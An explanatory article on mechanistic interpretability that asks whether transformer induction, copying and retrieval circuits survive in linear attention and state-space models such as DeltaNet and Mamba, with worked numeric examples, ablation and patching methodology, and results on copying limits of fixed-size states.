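# Do Linear Attention and State-Space Models Keep the Circuits Found in Transformers?

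## Induction, copying and retrieval circuits in softmax transformers

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Most recent language models are transformers, whose layers move information between tokens by softmax attention, which compares each token with every earlier token and takes a sharply weighted average of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal activity, which computations produce its outputs. Many of their findings describe circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Most of the well-known circuits come from transformers with softmax attention, but developers now replace some or all of that attention with layers that need less computation and keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens.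 Whether the known circuits survive this replacement is settled in some cases and open in others, and answering the question requires understanding how the original circuits work.

### The residual stream and the attention head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a set of components that communicate through one shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, the learned vector that stands for that token. Every later component "reads" the stream by applying a linear projection to it and "writes" by adding its own output back. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. So the stream at position i is always a plain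 sum:

xᵢ = embedding of token i + everything that earlier components have added at position i

Some models also add a vector that encodes the position. Each component's output stays in the sum, so a component in layer 20 can read what a component in layer 3 wrote, provided that its projection covers the directions the earlier one used. A single attention head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so the sum can carry many such signals at once.

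An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. One head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream with three learned matrices, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and then:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the size of the query and key vectors, and the sums run over position i and all positions before it. The first line gives the attention weight Aᵢⱼ, which depends only on how well the query at i matches the key at j. The exponential makes attention sharp, so a key that scores 5 points above another gets about 150 times the weight. In the second line, the value and output matrices determine which part of the stream at j the head takes and how it writes that part at i. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separate query-key and output-value circuits because either can change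 while the other stays fixed.

### Copying and the induction circuit

A head copies when its output-value circuit turns a token's vector into a higher score for that same token. Copying is common, even in a one-layer transformer with only attention, where Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. In such a model, the key at each position reflects only the token there. A head can therefore favour earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training data, but it cannot favour a token because of what came before it in the current text.

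Induction needs this. For example, after "Marta Quill waved. Marta", a good guess for the next token is "Quill", even if the training data never contained the name.

The association step happens in the first layer, where a previous-token head at each position gives nearly all its attention weight to the position just before. At position 2, the head takes the vector for "Marta" and adds it to the residual stream, in a different subspace from the one that encodes "Quill". Position 2 now encodes both its own token, "Quill", and the previous token, "Marta". Position 3 likewise encodes "waved" and "Quill".

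Retrieval happens in the second layer, at the second "Marta", where the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its key matrix reads from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 encodes "Marta" rather than "Quill". The query matches this key, so position 2 gets most of the attention weight. The output-value circuit then copies the token at position 2, "Quill", which raises that token's score.

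The circuit works for any tokens A and B, so it also completes repeated strings of random tokens. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes little. Trained circuits are somewhat more complicated than this minimal version. In a correction to their original analysis, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would allow matching on more than one preceding word.

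### From small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of what transformers learn from their context. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence, where it must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that following token's score. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

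Across 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in that window, and the loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error). One-layer models showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

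new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, where s is a learned number between 0 and 1

With these "smeared keys", one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The group also switched off heads one at a time in the small models. In those without feed-forward layers (the per-token networks that normally sit between attention layers), almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

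Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker for larger models. It is causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large models, on which they ran no such removals. In the large models, something else that formed in the same window could have produced the gain.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) supplied the missing interventions by disabling the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B that scored highest on induction. One task was to say whether four letters repeat a pair, given ten labelled examples. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while disabling as many random heads in the same layers left it at 85.9%. Blocking only the induction pattern in the top-scoring heads, with the rest of their function intact, gave 65.3%, so losing that pattern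 caused most of the drop.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion after testing 12 models on natural-language tasks. They found that learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads score high on both the induction and function-vector measures. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. In most of the models, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a standard transformer and in two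 variants that grow or loop their layers.

The broad hypothesis of 2022 has not held up as a general account of learning from examples, but the narrower claim that induction circuits complete repeated sequences is well supported. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights to score how well each component's output directions line up with each later component's input directions. Wang used these scores to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and deleting it removed 82–96% of the induction ability in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

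Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified a related type of head, the retrieval head, which copies an answer out of a long document. As the model reproduces a sentence planted in unrelated text, the head puts its greatest attention weight on the token that the model is about to output. Only about 5% of heads do this, but switching off the top 50 brought every tested model's score on the planted-sentence test below 50, while switching off random heads had a much smaller effect.

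### Ablation and patching

Most of these results rest on ablation, in which researchers disable a component and measure what the model can no longer do. They set the component's output either to zero or to its average over many texts. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studies a 51-million-parameter transformer that learned to read a secret code in a story and repeat it when asked. Zeroing four heads in the first layer cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%. Zeroing four others in the same layer left accuracy at 85%, which rules out the explanation that any damage to that layer would have the same effect. Zeroing only one of the first four heads at a time left accuracy at 60% or higher, because the heads are partly redundant.

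An ablation of this kind can show that a set of components is necessary for a behaviour on the texts tested, but not what the components compute. Xu had to learn that by looking at where the heads attended. A weak effect is also poor evidence that a component is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which take over when the usual head fails and in one study compensated for about 70% of its contribution.

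Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the five heads this code ranked highest were entirely different from the top five under a correct ablation. Most of the correct top five were in the first two layers, and Huang could not establish that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Heads can be necessary for an induction task because they do general processing that other tasks also need. The same ablation error can occur in any layer whose units share an output projection, with or without attention.

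Patching, which replaces a component's activation with one recorded on a different input, is more targeted than silencing the component. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output overwritten by the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike, such as any that encode "the answer is a place".

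The direction of activation patching also matters. Putting activations from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring either alone does nothing, but corrupting either breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring one restores the output, but corrupting only one does not break it. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

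Patching also has limitations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched activations often fall outside the range a model produces by itself. In some of its constructed examples, such activations switch on a normally inactive pathway and still produce the answer that the hypothesis predicted. How often this happens in practice is disputed, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Patching one site at a time is also a weak test of whether two components are connected, which matters because a circuit includes the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared single with joint patching in 185 runs on three models. In 171 of those runs, patching both sites at once made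 the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible.

### Four levels of preservation

To say that a new architecture "preserves" a circuit can mean four quite different things, and each asks for its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What the two models share | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same outputs on the task | Test scores; loss on repeated text |
| Algorithm | The same intermediate steps | Patching of the intermediate results |
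| Components | Corresponding units for each step | Ablation of those units; attention patterns |
| Representation | The same directions for the same information | Maps fitted between the models' activations |

Even two transformers can behave the same way while using different algorithms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second route to induction, which they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. At the second "Marta", an early head attends to the first "Marta" and copies its position, 1. A later head shifts that position forward by one, attends to position 2 and copies "Quill". The prediction is the same, but this route skips the association step, so it needs no record at "Quill" of the token before it. Overwriting that record would disrupt the standard circuit but not pointer arithmetic, so patching can distinguish the two even when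 their test scores are the same.

The smeared-key model runs the same induction algorithm with different components. It still ties each token to its predecessor and looks the pair up later, but a single learned number inside the head replaces the previous-token head. Someone who searched the model for previous-token heads would find none and might wrongly conclude that it had no induction circuit. They could make the same mistake with several of the layers that replace softmax attention, because those layers contain a small filter over neighbouring tokens that could also tie each token to its predecessor.

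The components a model relies on can differ between training runs of the same architecture. Xu trained the secret-code model six times, varying only the random seed, and all six runs learned the task. In one run, accuracy stayed at 94% with all 32 heads in the last two layers removed. In another, removing four heads from those layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, although this run also relied on first-layer heads. To show that a different architecture moved a circuit, a study therefore has to find a larger difference than changing the seed produces.

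Representation is the strictest level of comparison, and two models can differ there while matching at every level above it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Each head would still do the same job, but a direction that stood for "the previous token was Marta" in the original would mean something else in the rotated copy. Researchers therefore usually fit a map between two models' activations before looking for shared directions, and that map has to be simple. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm, so a match that depends on such a map is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

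## How linear attention and state-space layers replace softmax

Softmax attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Both this memory and the computation for each new token grow with the length of the text, so total computation grows with the square of the length. Linear attention and state-space models (SSMs) instead add each token's key and value to a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size, and then discard them. Computation per token stays constant, but later queries can read only from the combined state.

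### Linear attention

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived linear attention from the softmax formula. Written as one fraction, without the output matrix, that formula is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

The exponential measures how similar a query and a key are, and other non-negative functions can do that job. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose functions that split into a product φ(q)·φ(k), where the feature map φ turns a query or key into a new vector:

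outputᵢ = Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)

The same φ(qᵢ) now multiplies every term, so it can move outside both sums:

outputᵢ = Sᵢ φ(qᵢ) / (zᵢ·φ(qᵢ)), with Sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Neither S nor z depends on the query. The layer can therefore build them up as tokens arrive, with one addition each:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

S is a matrix with one row per component of the value and one column per feature, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The exponential in softmax can't be computed exactly this way, because writing it as a dot product of query features and key features would require φ to have infinitely many features.

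Linear attention retrieves a value less accurately than softmax in this two-token example. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 10, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 20. The query is (1, 0), which matches the first key, so the head should return 10. The query's dot product is 1 with the first key and 0.6 with the second. A softmax head that multiplies these by 10 before taking the exponential gives the first token about 55 times the weight of the second and returns about 10.2. Linear attention with the simplest feature map, φ(x) = x, uses the dot products themselves as weights. Its state is S = 10·(1, 0) + 20·(0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16), and the sum of its keys is z = (1.6, 0.8). The query's dot product is 22 with S and 1.6 with z, so the head returns 22/1.6 = 13.75.

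The error occurs because the two keys overlap, so a query for the first also retrieves part of the second value. Only orthogonal keys, whose dot product is zero, avoid this interference. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that a space with n dimensions has room for at most n mutually orthogonal keys, so interference can become unavoidable in longer texts.

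Softmax attention has the same overlapping keys, but its sharpness suppresses the overlap. This sharpness depends on the factor of 10, without which softmax would return 14.0, slightly worse than linear attention. A softmax head can become as sharp as necessary by learning longer queries and keys. In linear attention with φ(x) = x, making the query ten times as long multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the result is still 13.75.

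### Feature maps

Katharopoulos and colleagues used φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, which adds 1 to each positive component and replaces each negative component x with eˣ. This map keeps all weights positive but does not approximate softmax's exponential. In the example, both keys happen to score 5 under this map, so the layer returns 15, the plain average. A trained model can learn keys that suit its feature map, so the example shows a worse result than would occur in practice.

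Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, approximated the exponential with random features. Their method rests on an exact identity:

exp(q·k) = average over random ω of exp(ω·q − |q|²/2) · exp(ω·k − |k|²/2)

The Performer draws m random vectors ω, each with independent standard normal entries, and uses exp(ω·x − |x|²/2)/√m as the feature for each one. Earlier random features used sines and cosines, which can be negative. Their estimates have large errors when an attention weight is close to zero, as most are, and can make the denominator negative. These errors degraded training or prevented it. The Performer's features are always positive, and the error of their estimates shrinks to zero as the weight does.

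Large weights are harder to approximate with random features. In Choromanski and colleagues' error formula, the expected squared error with m random features, divided by the square of the true value, is about exp(|q + k|²)/m. To give the matching key in the example a score of 10, the query and key must each have a length of about √10, which makes |q + k|² equal to 40. With independent random vectors, it would then take more than 10¹⁷ features to make the typical error as small as the value itself. Random features are therefore much better suited to heads that spread their attention than to heads that pick out one token, as induction heads do.

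Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, took the first terms of the exponential's Taylor series for their model Based:

φ(q)·φ(k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2

The squared term needs a feature for every pair of components, so Based shrinks queries and keys to 16 dimensions, which yields 153 features. The approximation is close only for small scores. With scores of 1 and 0.6, the example returns 14.2, against 14.0 for softmax. With scores of 10 and 6, it returns 12.9, against 10.2 for softmax. If the scores keep growing in the same ratio, the result still stays above 12.6, because a square grows far more slowly than an exponential.

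Closeness to softmax may not be what makes a feature map good. Arora and colleagues tested different maps in language models of about 360 million parameters. The Taylor map scored 11.7% on extracting facts from documents and the Performer map scored 0.4%, but the Performer version had only 16 features. In a synthetic recall test that took state size into account, the Taylor map, elu(x) + 1 and an even simpler map that sets negative components to zero all did well. Much of the Taylor map's advantage may therefore come from the larger state it creates without extra parameters.

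A feature map can also be learned. Hedgehog (2024) trains a small feature map to produce attention weights that match those of a softmax head, which is mainly useful for converting existing transformers to linear attention.

Many later models keep the feature map simple and change how the state is updated. They also tend to drop the denominator because z grows with every token, which Schlag and colleagues noted can make the computation unstable. Without the denominator, the example returns 22, and later normalisation controls the scale. From here on, k and q stand for keys and queries after any feature map.

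### Decay gates and the delta rule

A decay gate shrinks the old state before adding the new token:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, with αₜ between 0 and 1

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) lists several recent models as variants of one such memory with different update rules. RetNet uses a fixed α, Mamba-2 computes a new α from each token, and gated linear attention (GLA) computes a separate decay for each feature of the key, and so for each column of S. With α = 0.5 at the second token, the example's query for the first key returns 0.5·10 + 0.6·20 = 17. The first value contributes only 5 and the second still contributes 12, so decay does not make an old association easier to find. Decay helps when the old association no longer matters. A query for the second key returns 26 without decay and 23 with it, which is closer to the correct 20.

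The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention in a model now known as DeltaNet, deals with overlap at the moment of writing. The layer first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ, with βₜ between 0 and 1

The layer computes the write strength β from the current token. In the example, with β = 1, the state after the first token is (10, 0). Reading it with the second key gives 6, so the layer writes the missing 14 and the state becomes (10, 0) + 14·(0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2). The second key now returns 20, but the first returns 18.4 instead of 10, because the correction for the second token also changed the first key's result.

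The state had room for both pairs, since (10, 17.5) would return 10 and 20 exactly, but one pass through the tokens in order did not produce that state. If the same two tokens appeared again, the error on the first would fall from 8.4 to about 3.0, and further repetitions would shrink it towards zero. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes the rule as one step of gradient descent per token on the error |Sk − v|²/2, with β as the learning rate.

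Yang and colleagues combined the two ideas in Gated DeltaNet, which decays the state first and then applies the delta rule to what remains:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with each update rule and asked them to recall one item planted in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Passkey in repeated filler | Number in real essays | Long identifier in real essays |
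|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 (decay only) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

When the filler text is repetitive, the model has little else to store, so DeltaNet keeps the item, but Mamba-2's decay erases it. Real essays fill the state with competing associations, which DeltaNet can't clear quickly because it has no decay. The long identifier is hard for all three models, but less so for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which use a delta rule. The differences between the three were smaller on practical retrieval tasks, where Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, Mamba-2 29.8% and DeltaNet 26.2%, compared with 37.0% for a transformer.

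Newer variants control the memory more finely. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with the older designs. Kimi Delta Attention gives each key feature its own decay rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 also uses separate gates for erasing and writing. In the paper's main runs, which used models with 350 million parameters, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss.

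### Mamba and Mamba-2

State-space models reached a similar update from another direction, the mathematics of systems that change continuously over time. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from a state h of N numbers for each channel, meaning each component of the layer's input:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here x is the input and y the output. The layer obtains Ā and B̄ from a learned matrix A, an input vector B and a step size Δ:

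Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

B̄ₜ = (ΔₜA)⁻¹(exp(ΔₜA) − I)·ΔₜBₜ

Earlier SSMs used the same B, C and Δ for every token, so each layer treated an input according to how long ago it arrived, regardless of its content. Such a layer can copy a token from a fixed distance back, but it cannot pick out relevant tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao call this second task selective copying, and they used it and induction to motivate their design. Their layers compute B, C and Δ from the current token, a mechanism they call selection.

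A state of one number, with A = −1 and B = 1, makes the role of Δ clear:

hₜ = e^(−Δ) hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ)) xₜ

If the current token produces a step size of Δ = 0.1, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and takes in 10% of the new input. With Δ = 3, it keeps 5% and takes in 95%. A model can therefore use a small step to skip filler and a large one to reset its memory.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the matrix A to one number per head for Mamba-2. With that change, C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value. In the notation of Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *StateX*, the update becomes

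Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ vₜkₜᵀ, with αₜ = exp(−aΔₜ)

where a is a learned positive number for each head. This is linear attention with a decay gate and no denominator, but it differs from GLA and Gated DeltaNet in ways that matter for circuits. Here Δ sets both the decay and the write strength, so within a head, a token that writes strongly also erases more of the past. Gated DeltaNet can choose the two separately. As Shen and colleagues point out, the heads of a Mamba-2 layer also share one query and one key, and differ only in their values and decay rates. In a transformer, each head can look for something different. Two Mamba-2 heads in the same layer look for the same thing and can differ only in how far back they look and what they copy.

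Both Mamba versions also contain a short convolution, usually four tokens wide. For a key, it has the form

new kₜ = w₀kₜ + w₁kₜ₋₁ + w₂kₜ₋₂ + w₃kₜ₋₃

with learned weights w for each component. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the order of operations in Mamba-2 as a local memory of the last few tokens, followed by the update of the long-range state. Gated DeltaNet applies the same kind of filter to its queries, keys and values. When Yang and colleagues removed it from a model of 400 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 27.35 to 28.95. Replacing the normalised feature map with one of two alternatives under the same normalisation raised it only to 27.6 or 27.7.

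### The mixing matrix and its rank

All these layers have a common form, in which each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ

M is the mixing matrix, the table of weights saying how much token j contributes to token i. For softmax attention, M is the ordinary table of attention weights. For a recurrent layer, one obtains it by following a token's contribution through every later update. Dao and Gu did this for SSMs in general, and in the notation used here the result is

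Mᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ Fᵢ Fᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Fⱼ₊₁ kⱼ

up to the write strength at j. The matrix Fₜ describes what the update at token t does to the old state. It is the identity matrix in plain linear attention, αₜ times the identity in Mamba-2, and I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ in DeltaNet. For the two-token example, with the query (1, 0), the weights are:

| Layer | Weight on 10 | Weight on 20 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, scores multiplied by 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10.2 |
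| Linear attention, normalised | 0.625 | 0.375 | 13.75 |
| Linear attention, no denominator | 1 | 0.6 | 22 |
| With decay, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 18.4 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

The weights are more informative than the outputs. The gated delta rule's output of 15.2 looks better than the delta rule's 18.4, but it results from halving the weight on the correct value. In the last four rows, the weight on 20 is always 0.6, because 20 is the newest entry and no later update has changed it. Only different keys, a different feature map or a weaker write would reduce it.

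Dao and Gu also showed that the fixed-size state limits which mixing matrices are possible. Suppose one cuts a text after token t and looks at the weights from tokens before the cut to tokens after it. Each of these weights is a dot product of two vectors, one that depends only on the later token and one that depends only on the earlier token:

Mᵢⱼ = (qᵢᵀ Fᵢ ⋯ Fₜ₊₁) · (Fₜ ⋯ Fⱼ₊₁ kⱼ)

Both vectors have N components, where N is the state dimension (in linear attention, the number of features). The block is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, so its rank is at most N, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of at most N of them. The bound holds for every input and every choice of gates, even if each row is divided by a denominator.

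Adding a third token with key (0, 1) and value 30 shows the limit in the example. The second key equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third, so in a layer without a denominator, reading the second key must return 0.6 times what the first returns plus 0.8 times what the third returns. If the first and third correctly return 10 and 30, the second returns 30 instead of 20, whatever the update rule. With more features, all three keys could be independent.

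Softmax attention has no such limit, since the exponential corresponds to infinitely many features. In a perfect induction pattern on a repeated string of T different tokens, each token in the second copy puts all its weight on a different token in the first copy, which requires a block of the attention matrix to have rank close to T. A layer with a smaller state dimension cannot produce that pattern exactly. It may still predict correctly, because the right token only needs to score higher than the others, so the bound alone does not determine how long a string a model can copy.

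Researchers can also use the mixing matrix to plot attention maps for models without attention. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) reports that the maps of a small Mamba model look similar to those of a transformer of comparable size, and *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the comparison to two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. Both papers plot absolute values for the recurrent models, which hides any negative weights. Softmax attention cannot have negative weights, so a visual resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The original Mamba also has a separate matrix for every channel, which can produce far too many maps to inspect by hand. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels.

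### Where the changes meet the induction circuit

In the "Marta Quill" example, the association step of induction requires a shift of exactly one token, so that the record at "Quill" includes "Marta". Arora and colleagues suspect that linear attention lacks the precision for such local shifts. A decay gate helps little, because it gives more weight to recent tokens in general and the most weight to the current token. A short convolution can make the shift directly by mixing the key for "Marta" into the key at "Quill". The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, which allowed one-layer transformers to learn from context, amount to a convolution two tokens wide. A layer with a short convolution may therefore not need a separate previous-token head.

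Arora and colleagues' tests of Based are consistent with this. Based has both short convolutions and softmax attention over a 64-token window, and either could supply the shift. The group measured perplexity on tokens that a model can predict by recalling an earlier pair. Removing the convolutions raised this perplexity from 2.07 to 2.09, and removing the window raised it to 2.11. In a version with more features, removing both raised it from 2.02 to 2.29. Each component seems to compensate when the other is removed, so an ablation of only one would understate the importance of local shifts.

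The other changes mostly affect retrieval, when the layer uses the second "Marta" to look up the right record. The feature map determines how sharply the query can separate "Marta" from similar keys, and the state dimension limits how many records the layer can keep apart. Decay weakens a record as the text goes on. The delta rule matters most when a key appears again with a new value. If the text later mentions "Marta Vance", a softmax head that matches only on "Marta" splits its weight evenly between the two surnames, and plain linear attention also blends them. With β = 1 and identical keys of length 1, the delta rule instead replaces "Quill" with "Vance".

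The final copying step changes least. All these layers still output a weighted sum of value vectors, so a layer can learn to turn the vector for "Quill" into a higher score for "Quill", much as a softmax head does. However, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet multiply this sum by a gate computed from the current token, which can strengthen or suppress the retrieved information before it reaches the residual stream.

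## How much a fixed-size memory can copy

Copying is a hard test of a recurrent state because the model must remember the whole text to repeat it word for word. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying for every model with a fixed-size state, including linear attention, Mamba and older recurrent networks.

### The counting argument

Suppose a model reads a random string and must then write it out again, always choosing its most probable next token. Once it has finished reading, its output depends only on its weights, which are the same for every string, and on its state. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. There are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens, and each output is correct for only one of them. Therefore

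probability of a correct copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A random string of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains 1,000 × log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 15,600. A model whose state is one bit smaller than that fails to copy at least half of the strings, and each further missing bit halves the best possible success rate. The proof holds for any update rule and any amount of computation per token, so better training can't overcome the limit.

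Real states are much larger than this. Shen and colleagues give the state size of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model as 25.0 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 400 million bits, enough in principle for about 26 million random tokens. The 1,000-token string would fill fewer than 1,000 of those numbers. Even if each number had only one usable bit, the limit would be 1.6 million tokens.

The bound therefore hardly limits copying for texts of ordinary length, but it assumes that a model can pack its state as densely as a compressed file. In practice, the rank bound limits how many records a Mamba-2 head can keep apart, and decay and rounding can reduce that number further. A head that keeps 99% of its state at each token shrinks a record to about 1/250 of its original size after 550 tokens. In a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, rounding could then erase that record when it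 is stored together with newer, larger ones.

### How a transformer copies long strings

The counting bound doesn't apply to a transformer, because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues also showed that a small transformer can use this memory to copy. Their construction extends induction from a single matching token to a sequence of n tokens, using two blocks. In the first block, heads that see only a short window combine the last n tokens into one code. In the second, a head finds the earlier place where the same n tokens occurred and copies the token that came next. Matching more tokens reduces ambiguity. For example, "Marta" may precede two different surnames in a text, but a longer phrase ending in "Marta" is less likely to.

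The construction copies a string perfectly unless some sequence of n tokens occurs in it twice. In a random string of length L, drawn from a vocabulary of D tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is below 0.04% when n is 2, and each increase of n by one divides the bound by 50,000. The transformer's width therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

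Transformers appear to learn something similar. Jelassi and colleagues trained one to copy random letters, then planted duplicate sequences in the test strings. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell with duplicates of five or more, as expected if the model matched on about five letters. Five letters are nearly always enough, since only about 4% of random 1,000-letter strings contain the same five-letter sequence twice.

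### What trained models copied

Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models and transformers of about 160 million parameters. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from 100 times fewer examples than the Mamba models needed. The group also trained every model until it copied strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers declined more gradually, and the one with windowed heads like those in the construction stayed almost perfect at 1,000. Softmax attention did not guarantee this, as a transformer with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token positions, was much less accurate on longer strings than the other transformers.

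The most plausible explanation for Mamba's failure on longer strings is that training on short strings taught it a method of copying that worked only at the lengths it had seen. It had not run out of memory, since a string of 60 random letters contains only 282 bits, at 4.7 bits per letter, and a Mamba model of the same size learned to copy much longer strings when given enough examples. Rounding is also an unlikely cause over so short a distance.

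In two lookup tasks, Mamba received a string and a short sequence taken from it, and had to produce the tokens that followed that sequence in the string. When the sequence came after the string, as in induction, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens used in training. When the sequence came first, Mamba remained perfect on longer strings, because it could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. So Mamba could learn to match and copy, but had trouble storing a long string before it received the sequence to look up.

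The group also tested pretrained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, comparing Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. The smallest transformer copied passages of web text better than the largest Mamba, even though the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than Pythia. The largest Mamba copied no shuffled strings of 300 tokens correctly, although such a string contains at most about 4,700 bits, so its usable capacity was evidently far below its nominal capacity. The smallest transformer was also better than the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. These results are for the first generation of Mamba, and later designs have larger states and different update rules.

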